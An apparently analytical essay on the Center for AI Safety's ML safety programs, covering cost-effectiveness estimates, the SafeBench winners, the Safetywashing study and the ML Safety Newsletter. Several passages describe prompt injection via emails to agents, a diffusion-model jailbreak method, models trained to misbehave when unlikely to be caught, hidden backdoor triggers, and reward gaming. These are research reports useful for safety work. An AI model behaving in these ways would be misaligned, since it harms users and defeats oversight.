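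*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* includes a simple example. A program spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates, who graduate in two years and retire 58 years after that. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the program, they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it, on something of no relevance to safety. Everything else is average, with no discount for time:

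0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student

10 × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs

11.6 ÷ 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million

The modelers then replaced these simple assumptions with their estimates for each real program, a few at a time. This is what happened to MLSS:

| Estimates included so far | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Chance of a research career, and in which job | 90 | 270 |
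| Ability and relevance of research | 340 | 1,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 6.4 | 19 |

The final figures for all the programs, and for two ways of simply paying a researcher, were:

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
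| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| A scientist working on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| A PhD student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

MLSS scored low mainly because the modelers thought it only slightly changed how relevant its students' later research was. This fits the fact that most of its students were already interested in safety. The low score probably isn't why CAIS dropped MLSS, because Intro to ML Safety had already replaced it in fall 2022. CAIS expected the replacement to be more cost-effective but published no estimate for it.

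The comparison with paying a scientist also sets a higher bar than it appears to. When a reader asked how one year of work could be worth 84 QARYs, the modelers replied that they had assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs before small deductions. An average scientist working on adversarial robustness for the same $500,000 would produce about 0.84 QARYs, or 1.7 per $1 million, and MLSS produces 11 times as many per $1 million.

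### How much the figures depend on guesses

The modelers called their inputs "first-pass guesses". They estimated most of them second-hand after brief thought, then adjusted them for consistency and for disagreements between CAIS staff and outside practitioners.

The most important guesses are about what people study after an event. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, CAIS assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students had a 50% chance of already working on trojan research, with a relevance of 10, and a 50% chance of doing other work, with a relevance of 0.1. If 2% of their research then moves to trojans, the average relevance rises from 5.05 to 5.15. Much of the program's value comes from that small difference lasting for years.

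The social's score depends on a similar guess. One reader found that, in the code, average relevance among attendees rises from about 0.21 to 0.26. With roughly 300 attendees, 150 QARYs works out to half a year of quality-adjusted research per person from a single social, which the reader found surprising. I do too, given that CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

The social would be worth $5,200 even with a far smaller effect, but the workshop has less room for error. If the workshop shifted research by a twentieth of what CAIS assumed, it would do no better than paying the scientist, and no one can tell by guessing whether the shift was that small or as large as the model assumes.

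The relevance scores are CAIS's opinions about which research matters. The modelers estimated that a prize for power aversion would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times as many as the trojan contest, chiefly because they had rated the topic ten times as relevant. They acknowledged that a result could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of relevance.

CAIS also discounted the value of future research by 20% for each year of delay, arguing that early researchers have more influence over a small, fast-growing field. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD, is worth 17% of one done today (0.8⁸). Together with adjustments for lower productivity and people leaving AI, the discount cut the MLSS figure about 50-fold, but the figures for the conference programs only about 14-fold. Undergraduate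 stipends scored more than three times as high as the trojan contest before these adjustments (18,000 against 5,500) and slightly lower than it afterwards.

People who think the best safety research needs more advanced models would discount later work less, or even prefer it. The modelers replied that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking that researchers could study, and that even a 30% discount seemed plausible.

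Another reader couldn't find the scientist's tenfold ability in the published code, where every ability setting appeared to be set to 1. A third asked which inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which from CAIS's own views, and whether CAIS had changed its programs because of the results. Neither reader got an answer in the thread.

To better estimate the shift in research, the modelers recommended comparing participants' publications before and after a program with those of similar researchers who hadn't taken part. CAIS doesn't appear to have published such a comparison for any of these events.

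## 2024 to 2026: the benchmark prize, the newsletter and the changing site

The benchmark competition that lost its funding when FTX collapsed returned on March 25, 2024, as SafeBench. Schmidt Sciences provided $250,000, half the maximum of the canceled version, and CAIS ran the contest from a page on mlsafety.org. CAIS no longer accepted a short description of an idea and instead required a finished paper or a thorough write-up with source code. Authors also had to publish their code and data, with possible exceptions for benchmarks that dealt with dangerous abilities.

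The categories were the site's four areas, although systemic safety was now called "Safety Applications", its third name. Hendrycks judged the entries with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, and Mark Greaves of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences program.

### The eight winners

Nearly 100 entries arrived, and robustness was the most popular category, according to the winners' page that the Center for AI Safety put on the site. The awards of April 2025, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* also describes, were:

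| Benchmark | Prize | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Skill at professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents resist instructions hidden in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How vulnerable language models are to eight kinds of backdoor attack |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
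| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | How well a detection method can spot a deceptive model from its internals |
| SAD (Situational Awareness Dataset) | $20,000 | What language models know about themselves and their situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find and correct mistakes in biology lab protocols |

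Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, exercises that security professionals use to practice and compete. The player must extract a secret piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable program or an encrypted file. Only someone who has broken the system can produce the flag, so scoring is easy. Cybench also splits tasks into smaller steps, because many are too hard for a weak model and a pass-or-fail score would hide partial progress. By the time Cybench won, the American and British government AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used it to test new models.

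AgentDojo tests a different danger, called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarize the day's email, and one message tells the agent to forward the user's bank details to a stranger. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of text, and can mistake an instruction in an email for one from the user. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Invariant Labs, which built the benchmark with the university ETH Zurich, says in *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition* that it covers both utility and security. It needs both because an agent could avoid these attacks by never opening an email, but then it couldn't do the tasks users give it.

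Poser won only a second prize, but it comes closest to the treacherous turn that Hendrycks worried about in 2021. It contains 324 pairs of language models. One model in each pair always behaves well in role-play scenarios, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. A detector has to tell them apart using only their internals. A patch of pixels triggered the image classifiers in the 2022 trojan contest, whereas Poser's misbehaving models respond to whether they are likely to be caught. They were trained to do so, though, and a model that became deceptive on its own might look different inside.

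The rules required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that progress in safety would not simply mean more capable AI. Half of the winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, BioLP-bench and SAD) fit this rule a little awkwardly, because they measure abilities and a better model will usually score higher on them. They are useful as warnings, and nobody is likely to advertise a high hacking score as proof of safety. But the judges were also supposed to consider how beneficial progress on a benchmark would be, and progress on Cybench means that models have become better at hacking.

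SafeBench accepted any paper that came out after the competition opened, including papers that would have been written without the prize. AgentDojo, for example, also appeared at NeurIPS 2024. The prize drew attention to good work, but it is hard to say how many of the hundred or so benchmarks exist because of it.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In July 2024, while SafeBench was still open, CAIS published *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of the problem behind that rule. A critic of the x-risk sheets had worried that researchers would present ordinary work as safety work, and *Safetywashing* looked for a version of this in benchmarks. If a model scores better on a "safety" test only because it is larger and smarter, a company can train a larger model and announce progress on safety.

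They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled every test to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That one combination accounted for about 71% of all the variation in scores. A model's capabilities score is its result on that combination:

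Capabilities score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + w₂ × (score on test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation could range from −100%, for reverse order, to 100%, for the same order. They arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

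| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
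| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore measure general ability about as well as tests designed to measure it. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

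Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low, but 26 models are too few to tell whether the true correlation for a benchmark like Discrim-Eval is below that threshold. With so few models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −10% to 65%. The results near 80% are much more certain.

A high correlation could also arise partly because companies that build more capable chat models put more effort into making them safe. The study partly addressed this by repeating several tests on base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. The correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, so safety training after the base model can't explain most of the pattern.

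Hendrycks's 2021 list treated "value learning" and "translating values to action" as separate problems. ETHICS, which he helped create, mostly measures the first, and models get better at it simply by becoming more capable. MACHIAVELLI is closer to measuring the second, and more capable models did somewhat worse on it. The clearest lesson for the list is that a researcher choosing between the two problems should probably pick the second, because general progress in capabilities seems likely to solve much of the first.

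The list's problem of "representative outputs", which includes getting models to express their uncertainty accurately, turned out to depend on the measure. Calibration means that when a model is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy:

Brier score = calibration error² + p × (1 − p)

This simple version is for a model that always states the same confidence and is right with probability p. Lower scores are better. Suppose model A guesses on four-option questions, says it is 25% confident, and is right 25% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. Model B says it is 85% confident but is right 95% of the time. Its confidence is ten points too low, yet it gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.06. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had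 a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. They still consider the Brier score reasonable for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

They conclude that researchers shouldn't trust verbal arguments about which problems are separate from capability, and should publish how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with it. Publishing the correlation is good advice, but the conclusion is a bit too harsh on verbal arguments, including Hendrycks's own. In 2022 he used such an argument to prefer honesty to truthfulness as a research goal. Two years later the data supported him on truthfulness, and the sycophancy result suggests that honesty is separate from capability.

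### The newsletter

In the autumn of 2021, Hendrycks had featured TruthfulQA in the first issue of the ML Safety Newsletter. He reported that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did 17% worse on it than one with 0.125 billion, and warned that the problem might get worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues tested newer models and found that the more capable ones did better.

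Hendrycks promised a monthly newsletter on empirical safety research that would be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". *MLSN #2* (Dan H, 2021), published that December, dropped the word "monthly". By the Center for AI Safety's *MLSN #7*, the opening "I am writing" had become "CAIS is writing", and by the Center's *MLSN #9*, "palatable" had become "accessible".

Issue 10 came out on September 13, 2023, so the first ten issues took about two years. The next four took almost as long. *ML Safety Newsletter*, an entry in Reletter's directory of newsletters, dates issue 14 to around the middle of 2025 and names Alice Blair as an author alongside Hendrycks. Issues then came out faster. Blair, who says on her LessWrong profile that she writes the newsletter, lists issue 17 in November 2025, issue 18 in January 2026 and issue 19 on March 12, 2026. Issue 19, which seems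 to be the latest, covered training models to confess misbehavior, among other topics. Up to that issue, the newsletter averaged about one issue every three months.

The first issue is a digest for people who already read machine-learning papers. Its sections follow the four areas, and each main paper gets a few sentences while the others get one line each. The lead item describes a way to make image classifiers more robust by adding a second, coarser encoding of the picture. On a set of cartoons, origami and toys, accuracy rose from 33.0% to 44.8%. Hendrycks admits that nobody knows why it works so well. Another paper found proxy gaming in a traffic simulator, a simulated blood-sugar controller and other settings. The issue never mentions extinction or AGI, in keeping with the 2021 plan.

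Issue 18 of the ML Safety Newsletter, which includes *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, covers only three pieces of research, all on language models. It gives each a one-sentence summary, a fuller explanation, and a passage headed "Why This Matters". The issue is no longer organized by the four areas. Readers need less background than in 2021 and get more help seeing why a result might be dangerous.

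The first item is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Most language models write one word after another, but a diffusion model learns to fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich gave a diffusion model the beginning of a compliant answer to a harmful request and had it fill in the request. When they tried the resulting prompts on other models, those from a small diffusion model achieved 53% of the harmful goals on GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method.

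The other two items are also about hidden behavior. In one experiment, researchers at Truthful AI trained GPT-4.1 to use bird names that were standard in 1838, and it began to express 19th-century opinions on unrelated subjects. In another, they trained a model on facts about the kindly robot from the *Terminator* sequels. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it acted like the killer robot in that film. The training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behavior, so a filter for either would have found nothing.

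That is a harder problem than the one in the 2022 contest, where entrants got labeled examples of the same kinds of trojan. The newsletter also describes a possible defense called "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. They recovered a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never reveal. The newsletter says researchers have tested them only on fairly small models with artificially planted secrets.

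The newsletter has arguably aged better than the rest of the site's program, but CAIS gives far more attention to its non-technical *AI Safety Newsletter*, which it announced in issue 9 of the older one. By November 24, 2026, the *AI Safety Newsletter* had reached issue 86, with a new issue roughly every two weeks. It covers politics, companies and incidents, and CAIS tells readers they need no technical background. In it, CAIS recommends the older newsletter "for highly technical safety news".

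### The homepage

CAIS doesn't seem to have announced a launch date for mlsafety.org, but the present site probably dates from early July 2022, about a month before the course went online. The site's picture files contain identifiers that Webflow, the hosting service, gives to each site and picture. These appear to begin with the time of creation, in seconds since the start of 1970. The site's identifier converts to July 2, 2022 and the logo's to July 6. CAIS could have had an earlier site at the same address.

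Longterm Wiki's *ML Safety* preserves the homepage as it was on March 20, 2026. The tagline reads "The ML research community focused on reducing risks from AI systems", and below it come the four areas with their subtopics. A second, undated copy, ML Safety, differs in small ways:

| | March 20, 2026 | Undated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tagline | "AI systems" | "advanced AI systems" |
| Robustness | Adversarial Robustness, Long-Tail Robustness | Adversaries, Long Tails |
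| Monitoring | Anomaly Detection, Detecting Emergent Behavior | Anomalies, Emergent Behavior |
| Project cards | Five | None |

The remaining subtopics are the same. "Advanced" suggests Hendrycks's main concern, future systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the page sounds closer to ordinary engineering without it. The two versions don't show whether CAIS added the word or removed it. The undated copy's missing project cards don't show which version came first either, because whoever made the copy may have saved only the text.

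By March 2026 the project cards were badly out of date. One advertised a social at NeurIPS 2023, though a newer event had been announced since. Tamirisa and Bharathi, in *ML Safety Social*, invited researchers to a meetup on April 25, 2025 at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Another card listed a seminar series as "coming soon", using a picture file that dates from July 2022 by the same reckoning, so the notice may have been up for almost four years. The competitions card led to CAIS's main site, safe.ai, and a link at the top of the site still pointed to SafeBench 11 months after the awards.

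The course page was in a similar state. Longterm Wiki's copy from the same day, *Intro to ML Safety Course*, opens by inviting readers to express interest in the "next semester", although the last cohort that CAIS is known to have run ended in August 2023. CAIS had, however, renamed one part of the course from "hazard analysis" to "safety engineering".

CAIS seems to have used "Control" rather than "Alignment" in one place without adopting it elsewhere. In the course site's "About" text, which Ecosyste.ms' *Introduction to ML Safety* reproduces from the site's code, the third area is "reducing inherent ML system hazards ('Control')", and its topics are honesty, value learning, machine ethics and "intrasystem goals". The course's first slide, as *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* quotes it, uses "Alignment", as do the notice for the summer 2023 cohort and the 2026 homepage. It isn't clear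 when CAIS wrote the "About" text, and the lecture titles in it don't quite match either the 2022 or the 2026 schedule.

### Where CAIS's effort went

While the site remained unchanged, CAIS directed its teaching at a broader audience. Its 2024 textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and the accompanying online course explain how AI systems work, why many experts worry about them, and what society can do. Neither requires a technical background. CAIS says on its homepage that it is "training 1000+ future AI safety leaders" with this course, but doesn't say how many have finished.

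CAIS also offers Introduction to AI Safety with Coursera, a large online course platform. The course covers malicious use, competitive pressure, loss of control, and ways of governing AI. It is probably the "new introductory course on AI safety" that CAIS's general newsletter announced on October 13, 2026. Unlike Intro to ML Safety, these courses are for people who might work on policy or just want to understand the subject, a much larger group than machine-learning students.

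The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers free use of 80 Nvidia A100 processors for safety research, because many academics can't afford to experiment on large models. Schmidt Sciences arranged computing support from CAIS for 27 safety projects that it funded. Free computing may be a better way to reach Hendrycks's original audience than a reading list, since researchers without computers can't do the work even if the arguments convince them. But the A100 dates from 2020, and 80 is very few by the standards of the companies that build leading models.

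CAIS's own research also continued some of the 2021 agenda. In September 2026 the center published CheatBench, which measures how often AI agents game their rewards. This is the same problem as the boat-racing one, but in systems that people use for real work.

In November 2026, mlsafety.org still had a place in the published plans of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). *CAIS Field Building*, the center's list of its programs, included the ML Safety Course, Intro to ML Safety with its small stipend, and a $2,000 scholarship for students who find a mentor for safety research. It called the ML Safety Newsletter "monthly". It also listed SafeBench as an active project and said that CAIS was offering $250,000 in prizes, although the winners had received the money 19 months earlier.
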